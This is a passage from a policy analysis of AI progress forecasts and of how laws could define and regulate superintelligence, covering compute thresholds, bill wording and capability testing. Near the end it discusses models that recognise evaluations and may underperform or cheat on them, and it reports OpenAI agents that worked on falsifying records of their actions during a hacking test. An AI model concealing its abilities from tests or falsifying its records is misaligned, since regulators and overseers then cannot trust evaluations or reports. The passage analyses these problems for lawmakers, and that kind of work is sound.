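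The new rate may not last. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research at once, around March 2026. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reported in October 2025 that GPT-5 used less pretraining computation than the model before it, because chips were scarce and researchers had found cheaper ways to improve models. OpenAI similarly attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and only in smaller part to AI doing the research. A company can catch up only once, so the rate should fall unless something else sustains it. Pachocki thinks AI could do so, and that it might bring an avalanche of improvements to pretraining as soon as 2027.

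The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is a product of how OpenAI measured it, according to thezvi in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. OpenAI's held-out text is a small sample of its own code.

Loss is also a poor guide to what a finished model can do. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. A Chinese news report, ITHome's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, gives the figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost the same loss but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on the index that Anthropic uses to combine many benchmarks. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than any of them but scored 137, below both o1 and o3. A forecast based on loss alone would have missed most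 of the progress between 2023 and 2025.

Other measures suggest that progress began accelerating earlier. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted results left out of the fitting. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, mainly because of models trained to reason before answering.

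Computing power follows a steadier trend. Genewein and colleagues multiply three yearly growth factors (1.5 for better chips, 2.5 for spending and 3 for more efficient methods) to get about 11, which they round down to 10. At that rate, effective computing power would grow ten-billion-fold in ten years. They think AGI may come within a decade or less, but also say that current methods might equally well reach their limits by 2030. Nobody knows how much computing power AGI needs, so the trend alone isn't enough to predict when it will arrive.

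### Scenario models

Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and three co-authors published *AI 2027* in April 2025. In their scenario, AI overtakes the best human programmers early in 2027, takes over AI research and reaches superintelligence around the end of the year. They wanted to make one plausible path concrete, but their own median forecasts were later, ranging from 2028 to the early 2030s.

The story is based on a simulation that uses the task-length trend to estimate when AI could do all of an AI company's programming, and then how much that would speed up research. With faster research, AI reaches the next level of ability sooner, which speeds up research again. The forecasters run the simulation many times with different assumptions and take the median.

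Small changes to the assumptions about feedback can move the forecast dates by years. In December 2025 the group released a new model that put the full automation of programming several years later than the old one had, mainly because they now expected less help from AI that could do only part of the work. In spring 2026 they moved their dates about a year and a half earlier, with Kokotajlo's median in mid-2028 and Lifland's in mid-2030. Thomas Kwa of METR had meanwhile built a much simpler version with eight parameters. METR reported in February that this version predicted AI would do 99% of AI research and development in about 2032.

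People who have checked the *AI 2027* scenario against events reach different conclusions. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, judges that AI is speeding up research several months ahead of the scenario's schedule. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds that the scenario's estimate of the length of real tasks AI can do is more than 100 times too high. Both may be right, since a company can speed up its research a great deal by giving AI many short tasks under human supervision.

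### Surveys and forecasting platforms

The largest survey from before 2025 is now mainly of historical interest. In October 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 published AI researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their combined forecast gave an even chance of this by 2047, thirteen years earlier than the forecast from a similar survey a year before.

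Some of its shorter-term predictions have already failed. The researchers gave AI an even chance of solving a long-standing problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, by about 2050. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is one of those problems, came in November 2026. In the 2022 survey, researchers expected AI to write simple Python programs in about 2027, and ChatGPT could do that within months. So researchers have badly underestimated AI at mathematics and programming. Their forecasts for physical work, such as a machine being able to wire a new house in about 2040, have not failed yet.

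A later survey is harder to score because it asked about a method rather than a date. Salvaggio cites a poll of 475 researchers, published in March 2025 by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Companies have since relied heavily on reinforcement learning, which one respondent might call a new approach and another might call scaling up a current one.

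Researchers who build AI aren't necessarily good at forecasting it. Platforms such as Metaculus instead let anyone submit a forecast and combine the results, giving recent forecasts more weight. In 2020, the median forecast on its best-known question about general AI was about 50 years away. By the end of 2024, the median was 2031. Metaculus can score its users on questions that have been settled, but it can't score them on this one until general AI arrives. The national security practitioners surveyed in 2026 gave a similar median for AGI, 2032, though they had no comparable record of past forecasts.

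### What company heads expect

AI company leaders mostly give earlier dates than the surveys. Dario Amodei wrote in June 2026 that if the trend linking computing power to ability held for only another year or two, it would probably produce "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". In May his colleague Jack Clark put the chance of recursive self-improvement by the end of 2028 at 60%. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft spoke in November of AGI "in the next few years". OpenAI is working towards an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

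Amodei's record is mixed. In March 2025 he predicted that AI would be writing 90% of all code within three to six months, which didn't happen. But by June 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic was reporting that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its own software. Amodei overestimated how quickly and how widely AI would take over coding, but people who dismissed his prediction altogether were further off.

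Clark's 60% forecast is more useful to a legislature than Suleyman's "next few years" because it includes an event, a deadline and a probability. Anyone can check in 2029 whether the event happened.

### Evidence that progress is speeding up

AI's results in mathematics surprised many specialists in 2026. Besides the Riemann hypothesis, AI systems proved that solutions to the equations of fluid flow can blow up in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. They also proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum computers, and refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a basic assumption about how hard some problems are for computers. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow (2026) reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that the refutation was machine-checked and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Genewein and colleagues suggest that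 if costs keep falling, almost anyone might eventually be able to launch work of this kind for a few dollars.

Pachocki thinks the same sudden change is plausible in AI research, where people have often overlooked simple ideas for years. He accepts that AI research depends more on experiments than mathematics does. A mathematician can check an idea by reading the proof, but an AI researcher has to train a model to find out whether a new training method works.

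The best direct evidence about AI research is METR's study of Anthropic, from 5 November 2026. The researchers spent about 11 weeks with internal data and interviewed around 15 staff. They found that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). They thought AI's help had probably caused most of the acceleration by October 2026. They were confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause, and they saw no bottleneck likely to stop further progress within a year.

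METR's broader estimate is that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, though METR wouldn't be surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. Suppose some dangerous ability is four years away at the old pace. It would be two years away at twice the pace, about three years away at 1.3 times, and 16 months away at three times. If the pace doubled and then doubled again after a year, it would be 18 months away.

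Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, similarly extrapolated from Anthropic's internal data. His extrapolation, reported in thezvi, suggests that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027 and might be doing nearly all of it by the end of that year.

Other readings of the data suggest a smaller acceleration. dprkay replotted METR's chart in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) and found that a one-off jump with the first Mythos model, followed by a pace about 1.6 times the old one, also fits quite well. Naam cites two economists, Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the gain. Outsiders can't settle this because Anthropic cut details from the public version. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of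 the company, defended the cuts by saying the details would show competitors how to speed up too.

Employees' estimates of their own productivity are much weaker evidence. Users of Anthropic's best internal model told METR that it made them about 12 times as productive. If they were right, very little of that gain was reaching the models, which were improving only about twice as fast. Anthropic reported in June that each engineer was contributing eight times as much code as before, but its *When AI builds itself* says that figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. A programmer can write more code without getting more useful work done.

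### Evidence from ordinary work

AI does much worse on real work than on neatly defined tests. METR found that agents' results drop substantially when it judges their work as a whole instead of using an automatic check. Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, published on 17 November 2026, tested six recent models on tasks drawn from Epoch's own work. Epoch graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees, and no model met that standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points more, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmarks. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, stick with their first attempt and have trouble telling which findings mattered most. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre, though.

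A model that falls slightly short on every task could pass many of them after a modest improvement. But a system meant to do research without people must be able to tell which of its findings matter.

Naam collects similar evidence from inside the companies. At an 80% success rate, AI could do real tasks that take people about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on benchmarks were 41 times too high for Google and 33 times for OpenAI. Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to a project, and an expert who knows it well might be up to ten times faster.

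Even a gap that large might not add much time. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which take a little over two years at the pace between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Slower growth would do more to undermine the short forecasts, and Naam reports that too. OpenAI's real-world figure rose much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the benchmark trend implies. But that is only four months of data, and it would be worth seeing another year of it before relying on it.

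METR has also found limits on AI's usefulness in research. In a test described in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model that volunteers had been improving since 2024. Each could spend up to $10,000 on a run. People needed about $2,500 of work for each 1% gain. The best AI models produced gains of 1 to 1.5%, and no model was better value than people on budgets above $3,300. METR published this in July, and stronger models have come out since. Such results can go out of date quickly. AI slowed down experienced programmers in a METR trial from early 2025, but data from about a year later, in a progress report by METR (2026), suggested that newer models speed them up.

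The evidence therefore favours the optimists about speed on problems with a clear test of success, and the sceptics on all other problems. Superintelligence as most people define it would need to solve both kinds of problem. The important unknown for a regulator worried about recursive self-improvement is how much of AI research has a clear test of success. McCandlish, summarising METR's conclusions, says AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

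### Why forecasts differ so much

In the survey by Grace and colleagues, the wording of the question greatly changed the forecasts. They asked some researchers when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines could do so for every occupation. The median answer was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, though the two should have been close because an occupation is just a collection of tasks.

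The forecasts below therefore can't simply be averaged.

| Forecaster | When made | Event | Central date | Range or other odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | April 2025 | Superintelligence | Around the end of 2027 | Authors' own medians: 2028 to the early 2030s |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland | Spring 2026 | Full automation of programming | Mid-2028 and mid-2030 | – |
| Kwa, at METR | February 2026 | AI does 99% of AI research | About 2032 | – |
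| Todd | November 2026 | AI does nearly all of Anthropic's research | End of 2027 | AI leads the research by mid-2027 |
| Clark | May 2026 | Recursive self-improvement | 60% by the end of 2028 | – |
| Metaculus users | End of 2024 | General AI, including a robot that can assemble a model car | 2031 | 25% by 2027 |
| AI researchers | October 2023 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2047 | 10% by 2027 |
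| AI researchers | October 2023 | Machines better and cheaper at every occupation | 2116 | 10% by 2037 |

An AI that did all of Anthropic's research but couldn't control a robot would fulfil Todd's forecast and fail the Metaculus test. Company heads' definitions vary as much. Amodei has described AGI as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, while Suleyman has suggested a system that can turn $100,000 into $1 million, according to Salvaggio. A trading program might pass Suleyman's test without being able to write well.

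Money can bias a forecast without anyone lying. Investors pay more for a company that expects to build AGI soon, and people who expect AGI soon are more likely to join such a company. Campaigners against AI risk have an interest too, since a forecast of AGI in 2028 attracts more attention and donations than one of AGI in 2048. METR accepts no payment for its work, but AI companies give it free access to their models, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

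The METR study is some evidence that self-interest alone doesn't explain the short forecasts. By Mowshowitz's account, METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration at Anthropic. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. None of them was selling shares, and they changed their minds after seeing data.

A company's formal statements also deserve more weight than its chief executive's interviews, because investors can sue over a misleading prospectus. Anthropic therefore had a legal reason to choose its words carefully when it told investors that it might "imminently" reach its own threshold for dramatically faster progress. But companies protect themselves by listing even unlikely risks in such documents, so this warning is not a forecast.

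### How long a law takes

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. ChatGPT came out 19 months later, and lawmakers had to add rules for general-purpose models to a draft designed mainly for particular uses of AI. The act entered into force in August 2024. Its main duties for high-risk uses now start in December 2027, six years and eight months after the proposal.

California's SB 53 was much faster. Senator Scott Wiener introduced it in January 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It could move quickly because it mostly requires companies to publish and report information, and because California had already spent most of 2024 arguing over Wiener's stricter bill, SB 1047. A law that needed a new agency with its own laboratories and inspectors would take longer to put into practice, even if the legislature passed it quickly.

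### What the dates mean for early legislation

The timing inequality uses *p*, the chance that a dangerous system arrives after an early law is ready but before a later one would be. Suppose that a law takes three years from proposal to enforcement, that waiting would add another three, and that the system has the same chance *r* of arriving in every year that it hasn't yet arrived. Then

*p* = (1 − *r*)³ × [1 − (1 − *r*)³]

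The first part is the chance that the system does not arrive during the three years of preparation. The part in square brackets is the chance that it then arrives during the next three.

At 5% a year, *p* is about 0.12 (0.857 × 0.143). Acting early gains little because both laws would probably be ready in time. At 15%, *p* rises to about 0.24 (0.614 × 0.386). At 50%, it falls to about 0.11 (0.125 × 0.875), because there is an 87.5% chance that the system arrives before even the early law is ready.

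People who expect superintelligence very soon have a weaker case for ordinary legislation than people who expect it in a few years. The case is strongest when the chance of arrival is about 21% a year, which means an even chance within three years.

Disagreement about dates affects the case for an early law less than the public debate suggests. Assuming a constant yearly chance of arrival, *p* is 0.23 if the median is two years away and 0.21 if it is six years away. Someone who expects superintelligence in late 2028 and someone who expects it in late 2032 should therefore value an early law almost equally. If the median is 21 years away, like the one for tasks in the 2023 survey, *p* is only 0.09. With the illustrative costs and benefits used earlier, acting early is worthwhile when *p* exceeds 0.175, which is the case for medians between about 17 months and eight years away.

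A faster law changes the result most for people with short timelines. The table keeps the three-year wait and varies the time the law takes.

| Time from proposal to enforcement | 5% a year | 15% a year | 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.14 | 0.37 | 0.74 |
| 1 year, like SB 53 | 0.14 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| 3 years | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| 6 years 8 months, like the EU's high-risk duties | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.01 |

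Speed hardly matters to someone who thinks AGI has a 5% chance of arriving each year, and a legislature can take its time over the details. If the chance is 50%, a measure that takes three months is nearly seven times as likely to be in place before AGI arrives as one that takes three years. Few ordinary laws pass within three months, so very short timelines favour executive orders, emergency powers, agreements among the companies, and short laws that give new powers to an existing agency.

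The constant yearly chance is a simplification that most forecasters don't believe. If the chance were 5% a year for three years and then rose to 25% a year as AI took over more research, *p* would be about 0.50, twice the highest value possible with a constant chance. The case for starting an ordinary law now is strongest for someone who expects a rise like this. A pause or a waiting period could also raise *p* by moving some of the risk from the years before a law is ready to the years after.

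Emergency action has drawbacks that also belong in the comparison. It can leave companies unsure of the rules, as the withdrawal of Anthropic's two models did, and a president can cancel an executive order as easily as Trump cancelled Biden's. Congress can sometimes act just as quickly. In 2008 it passed the bank rescue 13 days after the Treasury sent over its proposal, even though the first House vote failed. But the Treasury already had staff who understood banks.

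## Whether a law can define a system that does not yet exist

Even a fast legislature has to state which systems its law covers, and no superintelligence exists yet to describe. The law needs a test that a developer can apply before building a system and a court can apply afterwards. A speed limit works because the driver's speedometer and the police officer's radar gun measure the same thing, but no instrument measures whether a system is "smarter than people".

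Vague wording is especially risky in criminal law, because American courts can strike down a criminal statute that ordinary people can't understand. On those grounds, the Supreme Court in 2015 struck down the part of a sentencing law that covered any offence with a "serious potential risk" of injury. The Sanders and Casar bill, which carries prison terms of up to 20 years, would be open to the same challenge.

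Congress has outlawed drugs that did not yet exist. Under a 1986 law on designer drugs, a new drug can be illegal if its structure and effects are substantially similar to those of a banned one, so a chemist can't evade the law by changing one atom. But a court applying that law has an existing drug for comparison. The EU's AI Act also relies on comparison. Under the Act, a model has "high-impact capabilities" if it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. That definition keeps up with the technology, but it covers the leading models whether or not they are dangerous.

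### Four possible triggers

Lawmakers have four main ways to decide when a duty or a ban applies.

| Trigger | What it catches | What it misses | What it invites developers to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | Large training runs, before they start | Strong models trained cheaply; gains made after training | Stay just under the line |
| Measured capability | Models with a dangerous ability, whatever they cost to build | Abilities that nobody tests for or that a model conceals | Choose easy tests, or test half-heartedly |
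| Company size or spending | Firms that can afford the duties | Well-funded laboratories with no sales; small teams modifying a published model | Move the work to a separate company |
| Intended goal | A project to build superintelligence, before it has a model | A superintelligence that nobody set out to build | Rename the project and write less down |

A company's size is easier to check than a model's abilities, but it is a poor guide to danger. The draft that Obernolte and Trahan published in June 2026 put its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, according to Mondaq's *The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. Their FRONTIER Act lowered the revenue figure but added a spending test, and a company must meet both conditions. When Ilya Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024, the company planned to sell nothing until it had built a superintelligence.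 A company that followed that plan could spend billions without counting as a large developer, because it would have no revenue. The bill does combine the revenue and spending of affiliates, so a developer can't avoid the thresholds by splitting itself into separate companies.

Treaties have used purpose to decide what is banned. The 1972 convention on biological weapons bans germs and toxins in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification, so a laboratory may keep a little anthrax to make a vaccine. General-purpose AI nearly always has a peaceful justification, because a system that could overpower people might also cure diseases. A prosecutor would therefore have to rely on what the company had said and written about its plans. Public statements have become harder to interpret now that the White House calls all AI "super intelligence", because a company that advertises "super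 intelligence" might be selling an ordinary chatbot. The new usage wouldn't change what a ban covered, though, because a statute's own definition governs its terms.

### The definition in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

News reports disagree about whether the Sanders and Casar bill covers AI that matches human ability or only AI that exceeds it, because the sponsors themselves described it both ways. On 3 September, nearly three weeks before introducing the bill, Sanders and Casar published a summary covering systems that "match or exceed" human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", and MeriTalk repeated that wording. Their 23 September release, which appears in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes an AI that "exceeds" human performance "across most domains". The Associated Press, which received the bill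 before other outlets, also reported "exceeds" in a story carried by the Los Angeles Times. The later wording is therefore the better guide to the bill as introduced.

Each part of that wording leaves a court something to decide.

- **"Exceeds."** A system exactly as good as people at everything would be legal under the September 23 description and illegal under the earlier one.
- **"Human."** The release doesn't specify which human. Today's models beat an average adult at most written tests, but no model has shown that it can outperform large teams of experts in nearly every field.
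- **"Cognitive performance and capabilities."** Performance is what a system does, and capability is what it could do. A model that held back in a test would have more capability than its performance showed.
- **"Across most domains."** The answer depends on how someone divides up human knowledge. Suppose a model beats people in 12 branches of mathematics and 8 kinds of programming but in none of 15 kinds of office work. It wins in 20 domains out of 35, which is most of them. If mathematics and programming count as one domain each, it wins in 2 out of 17.

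The release also counts an AI as a superintelligence if it has "sufficient capabilities to destroy or disempower humanity", including by overthrowing the federal government, even if it fails the first test. A program that excelled at designing viruses but could do nothing else might therefore qualify. The Associated Press's version is narrower, because the system must be able to "plan and execute" the disaster, and a specialised design tool can't plan. Under either version, an expert witness would have to predict what the system could do, because nobody could safely test it.

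The 3 September summary also covered systems that somebody could "easily" modify to reach the forbidden level. This matters for models that anyone can download, because a user might retrain one to restore a dangerous ability that its developer had trained out. But "easily" could mean an afternoon's work for a student or a month's work for a laboratory.

Much of that summary resembles an older bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (ETO AGORA, 2025), which also uses "match or exceed" and "easily" to define superintelligence. However, the 2025 bill's definition covers only systems that have every characteristic on a list, including the ability to work independently for long periods towards broad objectives. That would exclude the virus-design program. Another bill, which would create a Defense Department committee on AGI, uses "match or exceed" to define AGI, according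 to BillTrack50. If Congress passed both that bill and one with the 3 September wording, the Pentagon could be planning to adopt technology that was illegal to build.

### Whether the ban would cover models already on sale

The bill's temporary pause would mostly leave released models, such as existing chatbots, available to customers, because the restrictions The Standard describes apply to training, modifying and newly deploying large systems. But the ban on modification could stop a developer from retraining a released model to fix a dangerous flaw, unless the bill or the new department made an exception.

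The permanent ban is less predictable. On 3 September, the day of the "match or exceed" summary, OpenAI released its Astra model, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it might be powerful enough to count as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). A prosecutor could have cited his statement as evidence under the "match or exceed" wording. Under the later wording, OpenAI could reply that matching people isn't exceeding them, and point to Epoch AI's tests on real work, in which no model met the standard expected of an employee on any task.

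The sponsors' list of "precursor characteristics" is more of a threat to current products. Roll Call reports that it includes the ability to deceive humans. Read literally, this would cover most of the market, because almost any chatbot can write a convincing lie. A narrower rule might cover only a model that deceives its own developer or user without being told to. The proposed department could also order potentially dangerous systems disconnected from the internet, modified or disabled, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. The pause would therefore protect a model already on sale only until an official decided it was dangerous.

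### Counting operations

Computation is popular with legislators because a developer can estimate it before training starts. A common approximation for language models is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to make a prediction. It does about four more per parameter to work out how to adjust them.

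| Parameters | Training tokens | Operations | At least 10²⁵? | More than 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| 400 billion | 45 trillion | 1.08 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |

Meta published models of roughly the first two sizes in 2024. The larger one is far behind today's best models, but a university that fine-tuned a downloaded copy of it during the pause would apparently break the law.

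Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula should count only those. A model with a trillion parameters that used 50 billion for each token would need 4.5 × 10²⁴ operations to train on 15 trillion tokens, fewer than the 70-billion-parameter model in the table. A court could check a developer's figure against the number of chips the developer used, how long they ran and what share of their capacity it used.

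The EU sets its threshold at 10²⁵ operations, while California and New York set theirs at 10²⁶ (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining frontier model*). The thresholds also have different legal effects.

| Measure | Line | Effect of crossing it | Who can move the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ | Basic duties; more if yearly revenue exceeds $500 million | The legislature, on yearly advice from a state department |
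| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ | The law presumes "systemic risk", and the developer can argue otherwise | The European Commission |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | More than 10²⁶ | Basic duties; more for bigger companies | A commerce under secretary, upwards only |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (bill) | At least 10²⁵ | Pause on development | The secretary of a new department, yearly |

Developers can also stay below a computation threshold through distillation, which means training a small model on a much larger model's answers. The U.S. House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act counts fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other substantial modification along with the original training run, so a developer can't leave out part of a model's training by calling it an update. The text doesn't mention the computation used to generate training data with another model, which the European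 Commission's 2025 guidelines include in the count.

### How a fixed threshold ages

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better methods cut the computation needed to about a third each year. At that rate, matching a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 3.3 × 10²⁵ after one year, 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two and 3.7 × 10²⁴ after three. The computation needed would fall below even the EU's threshold in just over two years.

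The rate is uncertain. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computation needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Halving every eight months is a 2.8-fold gain a year, close to Genewein's figure. Over three years, the plausible range would reduce the computation needed to between about 1/6 and 1/147 of the original amount. If AI's help with research turned a threefold yearly gain into a ninefold one, it would fall to 1/729 in the same period. A legislature cannot choose a number now that will suit all these cases.

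A fixed threshold can also come to cover too many models. As chips get cheaper, more companies train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, even though those models are no longer remarkable. This seems to be why the FRONTIER Act lets officials raise its thresholds but never lower them. Whether a threshold should rise or fall depends on the danger. If defenders get better AI at the same time as hackers, a model that could break into banks in 2026 may be harmless in 2029, and the threshold can rise. A model that can guide an amateur through making a biological weapon stays dangerous however many better models exist, so the threshold should fall as such a model takes fewer operations to train.

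The bill requires officials to review the threshold at least every two years. Even if they could lower it, a new figure would take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication. If the appropriate threshold falls by a factor of three each year, the old one could be about 15 times too high by then.

### Computation after training

Developers can also make a finished model more capable without further training. They can let it reason longer before answering, have it try a problem a thousand times and keep the best attempt, or run many copies that share their work. The FRONTIER Act does not count the computation used for any of these methods.

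Counting the computation used to run a model, as well as to train it, wouldn't help much. Producing one token takes about two operations per parameter, or 1.4 × 10¹¹ for a model with 70 billion parameters. If 10,000 copies each wrote 10 million tokens, they would use about 1.4 × 10²² operations, roughly 0.2% of the computation used to train the model in the first row of the earlier table. Those copies working together might manage an attack that one copy could not, but they would barely change the total. A law could limit how many copies run together without supervision, or require monitoring above some number, but such rules would govern how a model is operated, not define which models are dangerous.

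Pretraining computation is also becoming a worse guide to which model is strongest, because developers rely more on reinforcement learning. The FRONTIER Act counts computation from both, but the total is harder to predict because a developer may continue reinforcement learning until the model stops improving.

### Testing for capability

Regulating dangerous abilities directly would make more sense, but a developer can't test a model that doesn't exist. The law could require tests at set points during training, and require training to stop if the results crossed a threshold, but someone would still have to choose the tests and the threshold. Under the FRONTIER Act, large developers would choose their own risk thresholds, subject to minimum requirements from the under secretary. Firms applying for a licence to assess the largest developers would propose their own benchmarks and explain how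 they would keep them up to date.

Fathom (2026), a non-profit that developed this system of licensed verifiers, argues that competing firms can improve their tests faster than Congress can amend a law. That is an advantage over a fixed test. But two firms might judge the same model differently, so whether the model counted as dangerous would depend partly on which firm its developer had hired.

The bill defines harm instead of intelligence, so a court wouldn't have to decide whether a model understood or intended anything. Among other things, the definition covers a model that acts with no meaningful human oversight and does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. The bill excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so a dangerous military system could fall outside the definition.

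### Models that recognise a test

A capability test is much weaker evidence if the model can tell that it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues examined whether models could distinguish records of tests from records of real use. Given one of each, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, could pick out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Developers have since released much stronger models. A model that recognises a test won't necessarily cheat on it, but a regulator would have trouble telling whether it had.

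Suppose one model in five has a dangerous ability, and a test finds it 90% of the time without ever raising a false alarm. About 2% of the models that pass are dangerous. Now suppose dangerous models recognise the test half the time, and when they do, the test catches only 10% of them. The test then catches half the dangerous models overall, and about 11% of the models that pass are dangerous. Running the same test again may not help, because a model that recognised it once will probably recognise it again.

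Car regulators have also had to deal with products that behave differently when tested. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect an emissions test and run more cleanly during it. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. American law already banned such "defeat devices", and researchers had exposed the difference by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads. Lawmakers could similarly ban developers from training a model to recognise tests, and require checks on how released models behave in real use. But Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software to cheat on purpose, while a model might learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. Checks on real use also come too late for a system that could do irreversible harm the first time it is used.

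The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report a model that deceives them to get round their controls, except in "an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior". The exception is sensible, because otherwise testers would have to file a report each time a test for deception succeeded. But its scope is unclear in some cases. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a hacking test when some of them worked on falsifying records of their actions. Because the test was designed to measure hacking, the deception would probably have to be reported, but a company's lawyers could argue that any misbehaviour in a security test is part of the test. Lawmakers could remove the doubt by requiring a report whenever a model's deception affected computers or people outside the test.

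### Keeping the definition current

The usual remedy for an outdated threshold is to let an agency change it. Under the Sanders and Casar bill, the secretary would adjust the threshold every year. Without limits on the adjustment, a secretary could raise it until it covered nobody or lower it until it covered a hospital's software. Under the 2025 Risk Evaluation Act, by contrast, the energy secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. That would leave officials very little discretion, but Congress would have to act each time the technology advanced.

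One compromise is to write a schedule into the law. The threshold could fall by two-thirds each year, to match a threefold gain in efficiency, unless the agency published evidence for a different figure. The agency could not move it by more than a factor of ten without a vote in Congress. Clear instructions and limits in the law would also make the agency's changes easier to defend in court, because since 2024 American judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law.

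Expiry dates force the legislature to revisit a rule, but they favour whoever benefits if it lapses. Saxena reported that the June draft would have overridden state laws on how companies build models for only three years unless Congress renewed the provision. If Congress did nothing, the states would get their powers back, and developers would have a reason to ask for a new federal law. An expiry date on the safety duties would instead give developers a reason to help block renewal, because the duties would then lapse. It would be safer to let only the threshold expire and have a stricter one replace it automatically.

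Lawmakers can also combine triggers. The FRONTIER Act's test for large developers requires both high computation and high revenue, so it covers fewer developers than either requirement would alone. If either one is enough to trigger a duty, the law covers more developers, but a small company with a harmless model may then have to comply.

The most practical arrangement is probably to use the triggers in sequence. A fairly low computation threshold would determine only who had to register and test, so including a harmless developer by mistake would burden it little. Stricter duties or a ban would then depend on the test results, and records of the company's plans would help a court judge whether it had broken the law knowingly. Officials would also need the power to designate individual models, in case a strong one fell below the threshold. The European Commission already has this power, and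 can base a decision on a model's abilities or number of users as well as its computation. This power gives officials more discretion than any of the other remedies, so a legislature that grants it should require published reasons and give the developer a quick appeal.
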